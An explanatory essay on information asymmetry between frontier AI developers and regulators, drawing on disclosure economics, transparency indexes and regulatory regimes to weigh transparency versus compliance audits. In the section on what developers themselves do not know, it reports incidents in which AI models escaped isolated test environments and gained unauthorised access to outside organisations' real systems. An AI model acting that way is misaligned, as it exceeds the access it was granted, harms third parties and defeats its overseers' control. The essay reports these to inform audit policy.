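# Information Asymmetry Between AI Developers and Regulators, and Whether Audits Should Inform Before They Enforce

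## What do AI developers know that regulators do not, and what is an audit?

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows relevant facts that the other does not know and cannot easily check. The seller of a used car, for example, usually knows more about its faults than the buyer does. Regulators have always had this problem with the firms they oversee. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2014) on Jean Tirole, who won the economics prize for work on regulating powerful firms, regulators typically lack information about firms' costs and the quality of what they deliver, which often gives the firms a natural advantage.

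The most capable general-purpose AI models are called frontier models, and the companies that train them, called frontier developers, have the same advantage over the governments that want to oversee them. Recent US laws and bills define frontier models as those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of these companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to include any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, because capability bears more directly on risk than the amount of computation does. Under either definition, the developer trains the model, runs most of the tests and keeps the records of what went wrong, while outsiders see the product and whatever the company publishes.

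### Hidden characteristics and hidden actions

Economists divide information asymmetry into two types. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) described both in terms of an agent, who makes choices, and a principal, whose welfare depends on those choices. The principal need not have hired the agent. Arrow counted a careless driver as the agent of the person the driver hits, and a polluter as the agent of society. In this slightly unusual sense, a frontier developer is an agent and the public is its principal, and the regulator acts on the public's behalf.

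A hidden characteristic, which Arrow called hidden information, is a fact about the thing itself that only the agent has observed. For example, people who buy life insurance often know better than the insurer how likely they are to die young. For AI, the central hidden characteristic is how dangerous a model is. In a joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government, which on December 2 urged a faster move to newer encryption standards. Officials got the information promptly in this instance, but an official who studied only released products would have had almost no way of discovering that models with this ability existed.

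Agents do not always volunteer such facts. In Arrow's example, factory managers in a planned economy may hide how much they could produce so that planners will set them an easier target. An AI developer's motives are more mixed, because an impressive ability attracts customers as well as scrutiny from regulators.

A hidden action is something the agent does, or fails to do, that the principal cannot see. In AI, the example is how carefully the developer tested its model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product can ship on time. Companies' publications rarely show the precise conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or left out a bad result.

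A regulator usually can't tell from outcomes how carefully a developer tested its model, so someone has to examine the testing itself. As Arrow explained, an agent's action influences the outcome without fully determining it, so a good or bad outcome may be due to chance. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of properly tested models have a serious incident within a year, compared with 2% of models whose developers cut corners, and that a regulator initially considers the two cases equally likely. After a year with no incident, the probability that the developer cut corners is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.99), or about 49.7%. An incident would raise it only to about 67%.

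(The economics literature often calls these two problems adverse selection and moral hazard. Arrow noted that both terms come from insurance and strictly fit only special cases.)

### What the developer does not know either

So far the assumption has been that somebody at the company knows the fact in question. Sometimes nobody does.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own old test records. On July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes three cases where its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration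 had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test) but missed a batch. Staff found that batch in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and nothing else of similar severity turned up.

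So the company had evidence of a break-in in its files for more than six months before anyone there knew about it. This is only one episode, and the account is the company's own, but it seems significant that the fourth incident came to light while staff were preparing records for an outsider.

Some facts about a model are unknown even to its developer, and there is no record of them to search. Nobody knows how a new model will behave in a use that nobody has tried, and trying it may not settle the question. It remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and there is little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise.

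If the developer knows a fact that the regulator does not, the auditor's job is to get it from the company and vouch for it. If nobody knows it, the auditor has to find it out by examining records that nobody has read or running new tests, which takes longer, costs more, and can fail. A law that requires companies to disclose what they know does not, on its own, require anyone to do this work.

### Who needs to know what

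The developer knows the most, but it also has gaps in its knowledge. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies have limited ability to foresee the risks their systems pose to others, and that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts.

Before there are rules, a regulator needs to know which hazards are real and which precautions work, across the industry. Once there are rules, it has to find out whether a particular company is following them. Evidence that is useful for one purpose may not help much with the other.

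The public, including customers, investors and insurers, mostly needs a conclusion it can rely on and an honest indication of how far to rely on it. Few people could interpret the raw evidence, and some of it should stay secret. For example, developers already withhold details of how a model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

The auditor is an intermediary between the company and everyone else, and needs access to the company's information. Depending on the scope of the work, this can include the model's internals, training records, logs of past tests, board minutes and interviews with staff. Adding an auditor creates a new asymmetry, because others cannot directly observe how diligent the auditor is either. Tirole analysed this arrangement in 1986, with an owner, a worker and a foreman who may side with the worker and hide information from the owner. An auditor that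 hopes the company will hire it again next year has a similar incentive to side with the company.

### Disclosure, evaluation, inspection and audit

People often use these words interchangeably, which causes trouble when somebody has to write a law.

A company makes a disclosure when it gives information about itself to the public or only to a regulator, either by choice or because the law requires it. The disclosure can be full and honest, but the recipient has to trust the company on that.

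An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give the model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Anyone with access to the model can run an evaluation, including the developer. The results are informative about the model at the time of the test, but much less so about the company, such as whether it guards the model against theft or how its managers respond when a result is worse than they hoped. An evaluation may also miss internal deployment, which is a developer's use of an unreleased model inside the company.

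In a government inspection, officials examine a company themselves, backed by legal powers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that developers then addressed. This kind of government evaluation is narrower than inspecting a company. For the wider job, Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors because they can pay higher salaries and expand faster than an agency, and because their involvement makes politically motivated investigations less likely. But private auditors lack an inspector's power to insist on seeing a document unless a contract or a law gives it to them.

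An audit is a structured examination in which someone independent of the company gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria or claims, and reports the result. An evaluation can be part of that evidence. A good audit report also gives an assurance level, which is how much confidence the conclusion deserves given what the auditor could see.

Not everyone defines the word this way. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk based on a survey of assessment efforts in industry, academia and government, Bogen concluded that auditing "means many, many things", from open-ended exploration to checking whether a single statement is true. Academic definitions tend to be stricter. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write that an audit typically assesses compliance with predefined standards. Brundage and colleagues also include audits meant to establish that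 a company's own statements are accurate.

The difference matters because under the stricter definition, somebody must write the standard before anyone can audit anything, whereas under the looser one, an auditor can start with the company's existing statements as the audit criteria.

### One skipped test, two audits

For frontier developers, the most useful of those statements are in the safety framework, a document in which a developer says how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The developer typically names the abilities that would concern it, describes how it will test for them, and commits to certain safeguards if a model has them. Specific commitments give an auditor something to check. Confirming a vague claim, such as Brundage and colleagues' example "we thought about safety before deploying this system", is worth very little.

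Suppose a developer has written in its framework that before every major release it will test whether the new model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The launch date is approaching and the test environment is not working, so a manager reuses the result from the previous model, which failed the task. The company releases the new model with a note that its cyber risk is low.

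Some months later, an auditor reads the framework and asks for the test logs, but there are none. Two engineers explain in interviews what happened, and the company gets a chance to correct factual errors. Up to this point, the process is the same for any type of audit.

A transparency audit requires a report of what the auditor found, but sets no pass mark and no penalty for the findings themselves. The auditor writes that the company committed itself to a test, did not run it, and based its public statement on an older model. The report also includes the company's explanation. The regulator receives the full report, and the public receives a version without the sensitive details. Readers then decide how to respond. An insurer might raise its price, or a large customer might ask for the test before signing. If reports on other developers show the same shortcut, the regulator has learned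 something about the industry that it could not have learned from any one company. It may also happen that nobody acts. Bogen has seen companies carry on after assessors identified a problem, and therefore wants the consequences of a finding settled in advance.

In a compliance audit, the auditor concludes whether the company met a set of requirements, and there are consequences if it did not. Suppose the law obliges developers to carry out the tests in their own frameworks. The auditor concludes that this developer failed to, and the regulator can fine it or order it to run the test. The company can no longer ignore the finding, but it has a strong incentive to argue that the new model was only an update, or that the old result counted as a test. Next year its lawyers may draft a framework with fewer promises. And if the test was a poor measure of cyber risk, the regulator has used its authority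 to enforce the wrong requirement.

Neither conclusion establishes whether the new model can break into networks, which is what matters most to people outside the company. Only the company knew that it had skipped the test, but even the company doesn't know what the test would have shown. Nobody will know until the auditor or someone else runs it.

### Which should come first

A staged regime begins with transparency audits and moves to compliance audits at a set date or when set conditions are met. The question is whether audits of frontier developers should follow that order or carry penalties from the start.

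*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an evidence dilemma that makes it attractive to have audits inform before they enforce. If governments act too early, they risk fixing ineffective policies in place, but if they wait, they leave society exposed to serious harm. Audits that inform first might supply the evidence without the wait. Good standards are hard to write now because, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

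The two stages are linked, however. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole showed that a firm that performs well under one contract may face tougher terms in the next, and that a firm that expects this will hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A developer that expects audit findings to become requirements later has a similar reason to be guarded with its auditor, even when the audit carries no penalty.

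The case for starting with transparency therefore depends on how people behave, and much of the available evidence comes from older industries. For it to work, auditors with no power to fail anyone would have to reveal things that companies' own disclosures leave out, and regulators, customers or the companies themselves would have to act on what they read. Enforcement would have to follow, and the harm done in the meantime would have to be tolerable. If audits without penalties mostly produce bland reports, or if the promised enforcement usually never comes, some duties need to be enforceable from the first day, and the practical problem is deciding which.

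## How wide is the information gap today?

How much an audit could add depends on how much outsiders can already find out. The most systematic measure of what companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. (Foundation models are general-purpose models on which people build other products.)

### What companies publish

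*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for disclosing a particular fact. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the company's flagship model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven agreed, and the researchers gathered information themselves on six more, including Anthropic and xAI.

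The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two disclosed nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they did to reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one.

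The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then lost nearly all of that gain in 2025, but the scores are hard to compare across years. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. The 2025 edition also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged about 22. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

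Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). From these figures, my best estimate is that transparency fell by well under 17 points.

A company earns points for disclosing information, and nobody goes into the company to check that it is true. The scores also describe models that were flagships in May 2025, a long time ago in this industry.

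### What regulators can obtain

Regulators have a right to somewhat more information than the public sees. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Together with the index, this comparison shows roughly who can see what.

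| Kind of information | What companies publish | What regulators can obtain | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and compute | Very little | EU: further documents on request. The federal bill would add code, training data and the model itself | Main data sources, size of training runs |
| Capability tests | Many results, few details of method | EU: detailed reports on models placed on the market. California and New York: summaries of risk assessments | Raw logs, exact test conditions |
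| Safeguards | Safety frameworks from large developers; otherwise uneven | The same frameworks, plus the EU's model reports | How well safeguards hold up; versions of the model without them |
| Security | General descriptions | EU: notice of serious breaches, even for unreleased models | Specific defences and their weak points |
| Internal deployment | Occasional remarks by executives | California and New York: confidential quarterly risk summaries | Which models exist, what they can do, who relies on them |
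| Incidents | Cases the company chooses to describe | Reports of serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Near misses, and incidents that nobody has noticed |
| Internal disagreement | At best, a whistleblower policy | Whatever staff decide to report | Objections, and how managers answered them |

Companies are fairly willing to publish capability tests, but outsiders often can't do much with the results. Wan and colleagues found that companies gave limited insight into their methods and too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that figure, a high score could mean that the model is capable or that the answers were in its training data.

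Voluntary incident reports can be surprisingly specific. In September 2026, Anthropic published a Threat Intelligence Report on misuse it had disrupted. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) recounts cases from the report, including a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali and guidance software for weapons in Yemen. This information is useful to governments and other developers, but the company selects the cases, and readers can't tell what it left out. Legal reporting duties reduce that problem for serious incidents. However, they don't show regulators what normal operations look like, so it is hard to tell whether an incident was isolated or resulted from a problem that had been worsening for months.

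Internal disagreement is probably the hardest of these to observe from outside. The index has indicators for whether a company discloses a whistleblower policy and whether some body reviews a model before release. A company could satisfy both even if managers had overruled engineers who thought the model was not ready. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, while the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper. Even with legal protection, an employee has to recognise that something matters to a regulator and accept the risk to their career before reporting it.

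### Models used inside the company

When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, regardless of what the company discloses. Internal deployment gives them none of this information.

The evidence that the gap matters comes mostly from the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code and that Claude was very actively involved in designing its successor. OpenAI's Sam Altman announced a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are executives' remarks, and the share of code a model writes is little evidence of what it has permission to do. The December 2026 statement on cryptography is better evidence of capability, because the models that found the weaknesses were unreleased at the time.

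The internal version of a model can also be riskier than the released one. Kwon and Casper note that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which they have built to comply with any request. Employees may give a model access to the company's private code or let it start training runs, which no outside customer could do.

Their main argument about information is that the usual regulatory process fails at the first step for internal models. Normally a regulator establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels the company to disclose information, assesses compliance, and enforces the rules. To establish jurisdiction over an internal model, the regulator needs to know how much computation the training took, what the model can do, and what the company uses it for. But it can't compel the company to disclose those facts until it has established jurisdiction.

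The federal bill is the clearest example. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from any covered developer, but officials would have to know about a developer before they could ask it for anything. The bill would also prohibit developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company that trained a model above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations and used it only for its own research could therefore break the law for years without triggering that prohibition. Officials would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

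I think this argument is weaker for well-known companies than for individual models. Officials do not need special powers to suspect that OpenAI or Google trains frontier models, and a training run of that size needs a data centre that is hard to hide. New York's law deals with much of the remaining problem by requiring large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. But a register of companies doesn't list their models, so an official may know that a company is covered without knowing that it has a much stronger model in daily use than the one on sale.

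The quarterly summaries that California and New York require should help with this, but they omit the underlying test data, and an internal model can change a lot between summaries. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. Each change looks minor, so none requires a new disclosure under the company's own criteria, yet by March the system may be substantially more capable.

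Sources disagree somewhat about how much checking SB 53 allows. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote describes an approach that trusts companies to manage risks and empowers government bodies to verify what they say. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in the law. They could both be right if California creates a way to verify companies' claims as it implements the law, but the power to receive summaries is not enough by itself to verify them.

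### What public testing bodies have to work with

Governments can also learn about models by testing them. In the United States this is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes testing American and foreign models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, tracking international competition and helping industry write voluntary standards. It works with developers through voluntary agreements and is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it is not a regulator in the ordinary sense.

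The centre has little funding for such a long list of tasks. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding at $11 million and reports a request to raise that to $28 million for fiscal year 2027. IFP, a think tank, put the centre's operating budget at $15 million and judged that too little for its tasks. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, thinks it likely needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By comparison, Anthropic settled a single copyright lawsuit in 2025 for $1.5 billion, more than 130 times the $11 million.

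The centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In November it still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

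The public now sees less of what the centre learns. Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to two White House officials in June about reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The centre did not stop at once, since its website lists a later assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. But by November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

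An executive order of June 2 assigned the measurement of models' cyber abilities to a classified process under the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but a month later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

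Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a list of what a model can break into would be useful to attackers. But it means that some parts of government can know much more than others. The NSA could know a model's cyber abilities in detail while the California officials who receive risk summaries from its developer know nothing about them.

The UK AI Security Institute likewise depends on developers' cooperation for early access. The EU AI Office is in a stronger legal position because it can request documents, and developers must give it detailed reports on models they place on the European market. For a model that stays inside the company, the Office mainly receives a high-level description of the developer's safety processes. All of these bodies need experts who can interpret what they are shown before they can make much use of better access, and developers are trying to hire the same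 people.

### How far the reasons for secrecy reach

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private, most commonly trade secrecy. Training methods, model designs and even evaluation methods can represent large investments, and Kwon and Casper accept that information given to a regulator might leak to competitors through a security breach or through laws that open official files to the public.

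This is a good argument against publishing how a model was built, but a much weaker one against disclosing it to someone with a duty to keep it confidential. Drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration, and nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a commercial developer can even publish a great deal, although IBM's models are not at the frontier and its rivals presumably have less to gain from copying them.

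Security is a stronger reason for withholding information, because it applies to regulators too. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief, and the most capable internal models are likely targets for foreign governments. An agency that collected copies of those weights would become a target itself. This favours still examining the most sensitive material, but on the company's premises. Once a company has fixed the weakness that let an outside tester break in, security doesn't explain why it should withhold the bare fact of the break-in.

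The risk of misuse justifies withholding some test materials from nearly everyone. The transparency index awards a point for publishing the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat a company's risk evaluations. If an evaluation involves asking a model for help with a biological weapon, a responsible developer should probably forgo that point, so 100 out of 100 is not the right target for a frontier company. But the developer can disclose that it ran the test, which version of the model it tested, and whether the result crossed its own danger threshold, without revealing anything harmful.

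Companies may also withhold information for reasons they are less keen to mention. A developer facing copyright claims has a motive not to list its training data sources, and one whose safety tests went badly has a motive not to describe them. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish these motives from a real concern about secrets.

One company that declined to take part in the index told Wan and colleagues that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

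## Why does disclosure alone not close the gap, and what does an audit add?

A company that refuses to answer a question about its product gives people a reason to suspect the worst. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a proof that, under certain conditions, this suspicion is enough to make companies disclose everything they know, even if no law requires it. If those conditions held for frontier AI, audits would add little to what companies already disclosed.

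### How silence unravels

Suppose ten developers each have one model, each with a different safety score from 1 to 10. Each developer knows its own score, but customers know only the range. A developer can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't lie. Customers pay more for a model they believe is safer, and they initially assume that a silent developer's model is average.

| Round | Score customers assume for a silent developer | Developers that now publish | Still silent |
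|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

In a process economists call unravelling, the better developers in the silent group publish their scores to avoid being mistaken for the worse ones, which lowers the average score of those who remain silent. This repeats until only the worst developer is silent, and customers can work out its score anyway.

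Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used boxes of apples to make the argument. If a seller says a box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Grossman's seller was a monopolist, so the result does not need competition. Customers also don't need repeated experience, since they can reason through the steps themselves.

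*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studies a "persuasion game," in which an interested party chooses what data to show a decision-maker. Its examples include a salesman facing a customer and a regulated firm facing its regulator. In equilibrium, the decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism" and treats anything missing as bad news, so the interested party does best by disclosing everything.

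Grossman concluded that laws requiring disclosure are unnecessary when disclosure costs nothing, and can do harm. A seller who fears a lawsuit over an omitted fact will disclose so much that buyers struggle to find what matters. But he advised "extreme caution" about this conclusion, because his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

### Why AI developers can stay silent

Frontier developers have not disclosed everything, and even the companies at the bottom of the transparency index have customers. Several of the conditions for unravelling seem to fail.

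Most importantly, customers must be able to check what a seller tells them. If they can't, all ten developers will claim a score of 10, and customers will ignore the claims and go back to assuming that every developer scores 5.5. The safest developer then earns nothing extra for the money it spent on safety. Grossman confined this part of his proof to statements that a buyer could verify after the sale at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. A developer's statement that its model poses low risk is more like the doctor's claim.

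The buyer in Milgrom's model could also verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and so could tell if something was missing. When Milgrom changed the model to let the buyer take in only some of the data, the seller reported the most favourable results and left out the rest. A rational buyer assumes that the missing results are no better than the worst one reported, but can't tell how much worse they are. Something similar could happen with a long safety report if few readers have time for more than the summary.

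Disclosure can also hurt a developer, for example by helping its competitors. Suppose that publishing a score sets a developer back the equivalent of 2 points. Developers 8, 9 and 10 still publish, because each keeps at least 6 points, more than the average of 5.5. The remaining seven average 4, so developer 7 publishes too. That lowers the average to 3.5, and developer 6 publishes. The last five average 3. Developer 5 would have 3 points left after the loss, so it gains nothing by publishing, and developers 1 to 5 all stay silent. Customers treat each of them as a 3, which benefits developer 1 most.

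A company's silence may mean that the news is bad or only that publishing it would be costly, as Gilson explained in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers*, crediting a 1983 working paper by Verrecchia. Gilson thought this was much less of a problem in takeovers, where the buyer can sign a confidentiality agreement and examine the information in private. An auditor can do the same at an AI company.

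A silent developer may also not know its own score. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) points out that this is enough to stop the unravelling, because customers can't tell a company that never tested from one that is hiding its results. If publication is free again and we add ten developers that have never tested their models, whose true scores also average 5.5, the tested developers with scores of 5 or more publish. The other four stay silent along with the ten untested ones, and the average score of these 14 is 65 / 14, or about 4.64. So even developer 4 does better by staying silent than by publishing.

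Unravelling also works less well when a product can harm people who did not buy it. It depends on customers paying less when they suspect the worst. Much of the danger from frontier models falls on third parties, so a customer who suspects the worst may buy anyway. A regulator could instead treat every missing result as a bad one, but this only works if the regulator can withhold something the developer wants.

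### Paying to check

An audit makes claims checkable, but it costs money. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) worked out when that cost is worth paying. In his model, one party has an income that only it can observe and has promised a payment to another. The second party can learn the true income only if someone pays a verification cost, which Townsend suggested thinking of as the cost of an audit.

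Auditing every claim would waste money. In the best contract of the basic model, the first party owes a fixed sum, and nobody audits it unless it declares that it can't pay in full. Audit money is therefore spent only on checking claims that would reduce what the party pays. For AI, the equivalent might be a developer's claim that its new model falls below the danger threshold in its safety framework and so needs no extra safeguards. A developer that admits its model has a dangerous ability, and pays for the safeguards, has less reason to be lying.

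Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than a fixed rule, because the threat of an audit can keep people honest even if most claims go unchecked, and each skipped audit saves money. He called this a major criticism of his own simpler scheme. But his model assumes that an audit always discovers the truth, which no one can currently expect of an AI audit.

Once claims can be checked, the safest developers can prove that they are safe, and unravelling can start again. Polinsky and Shavell's own model assumes that companies can make credible disclosures, for example by having a reputable independent entity attest to the test results. But if audits are voluntary and each costs the equivalent of 2 points, only developers 6 to 10 will buy one. The five least safe developers will go unaudited, which is a fairly strong argument for making audits compulsory.

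### When concealment pays

Consider a developer that has found a problem and is deciding whether to hide it. If it cares only about expected profit, it will conceal the problem when

B > p × d × (F + R)

B is what the company gains by concealing a problem, such as an earlier launch. The probability of an audit is p, and the probability that an audit finds the problem is d. F is the fine, and R is what the company loses when the finding becomes public, such as customers and investment.

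Suppose auditors examine a quarter of developers each year (p = 0.25) and find 80% of the problems companies try to hide (d = 0.8), and the fine is $1 million. The expected fine is then 0.25 × 0.8 × $1 million, or $200,000. Auditing every developer annually (p = 1) raises it to $800,000. Actual fines depend on the statute, but a $1 million fine would not deter a company that expects to gain $10 million by launching on time. The figures for that company are as follows.

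| | Audit one year in four | Audit every year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of a $1 million fine | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Loss from publication needed to deter, with the fine | $49 million | $11.5 million |
| Loss from publication needed to deter, without a fine | $50 million | $12.5 million |

The frequency of audits has a large effect here, and the fine has almost none. A transparency audit carries no fine (F is zero), but it can still deter concealment if publication would cost the company enough. The auditor's access matters as much as the frequency. If the auditor sees only what the company selects, and d is 0.1 as a result, even an annual audit deters concealment only if publication would cost the company at least $100 million.

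In practice R and B are connected, because part of what a developer gains by concealing a problem is avoiding the bad publicity that honesty would have brought. If that is the whole of B, then to deter concealment under annual audits, the publicity after a cover-up has to be at least 1.25 times as damaging as the publicity after a confession. With audits one year in four, it has to be at least 5 times as damaging. The lower figure seems plausible, since people tend to resent deception more than bad news, but the higher one seems much less so. If nobody reads the reports, R is zero, and a developer has no financial reason to reveal a problem that is expensive to fix.

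Raising the chance of detection or the penalty doesn't always produce more disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when either the damages or the chance of detection rises, probably because the damages go to the buyers, who will therefore pay more for an asset whose seller has disclosed nothing. Fines paid to the state and lost reputation don't compensate customers, so the result is probably a bigger concern for liability law than for audits.

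### Announcing the odds and gaming the test

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found, in a model of data deletion, that an auditor should tell companies how much it will inspect. When people ask an AI company to delete their personal data, the company also has to remove the influence of that data from its trained models. This makes the models less accurate, so the company is tempted to do the job badly. The auditor runs a number of statistical tests and fines the company if any fails.

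If the auditor discloses the number of tests in advance, the company can adjust to it, but the auditor also commits itself to a threat that the company believes. Lin and colleagues proved that disclosing the number is more cost-effective for the regulator, and in their experiments the company was better off too. This result applies to the amount of testing and doesn't justify publishing the test questions.

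This is consistent with Townsend's random audits, in which both sides know the odds of an audit but not the outcome of the draw. A regulator could announce that a quarter of all safety claims will be audited each year without revealing which ones.

Companies can sometimes game a test without knowing the questions. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that sees only the outputs of a company's service and wants to give every compliant company a reason to enter the market and every non-compliant one a reason to stay out. The paper proves that, apart from a technical condition, the regulator can do this exactly when every random mixture of failing models also fails.

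Many natural rules don't have this property. Suppose a service must refuse at least 60% of dangerous requests about hacking and at least 60% of those about biology. Model A refuses 90% of the hacking requests and 40% of the biology requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But a developer that sends each request to one of the two with equal probability will refuse 65% in each subject and pass, without improving either model. A stricter rule that excludes such mixtures would also reject a single model that refuses 65% in each subject, because the two services look the same from outside.

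Singh and colleagues note that checklists typically have this weakness, even if each item would work on its own. Their proof assumes that the regulator can't look inside the service. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could see that the service used two models, which is a good reason to give auditors more than test results.

### The incentive not to test

The inequality above assumes that the developer already knows about the problem. A developer that must disclose bad results can also choose not to run the test.

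In the example with twenty developers, suppose an untested developer is deciding whether to find out its score, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. If disclosure is voluntary, it will publish a score of 5 or more and hide a lower one, and customers will treat it as a 4.64 if it stays silent. Testing therefore gives it an average of 6.36, about 1.7 points more than the 4.64 it would get without the test. Now suppose a perfectly enforced law requires developers to publish every result. Customers then know that a silent developer is untested and treat it as a 5.5. Testing would also give the developer 5.5 on average, so it gains nothing on average by taking the test.

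Polinsky and Shavell's model is less stark, because companies can adjust prices to what they learn and so get some value from testing even under a disclosure mandate. But it still finds that a mandate leads companies to reveal more of what they know and put less effort into learning it. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall.

Shavell had earlier been more favourable to mandatory disclosure. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), he found that voluntary disclosure leads people to gather too much information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller can profit from good news and withhold bad news, so the seller may pay for an investigation that costs more than the information is worth to society.

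*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) showed that this conclusion depends on the seller and buyer starting out equally ignorant. Its example is a homeowner who suspects there is water under her house. If she would have to show buyers a surveyor's report, she may prefer not to hire a surveyor and let them assume her house is like any other. When a survey would help someone repair the damage, the owners who most need one are therefore the ones who avoid it. A developer that suspects its new model could help with a serious cyberattack is in much the same position.

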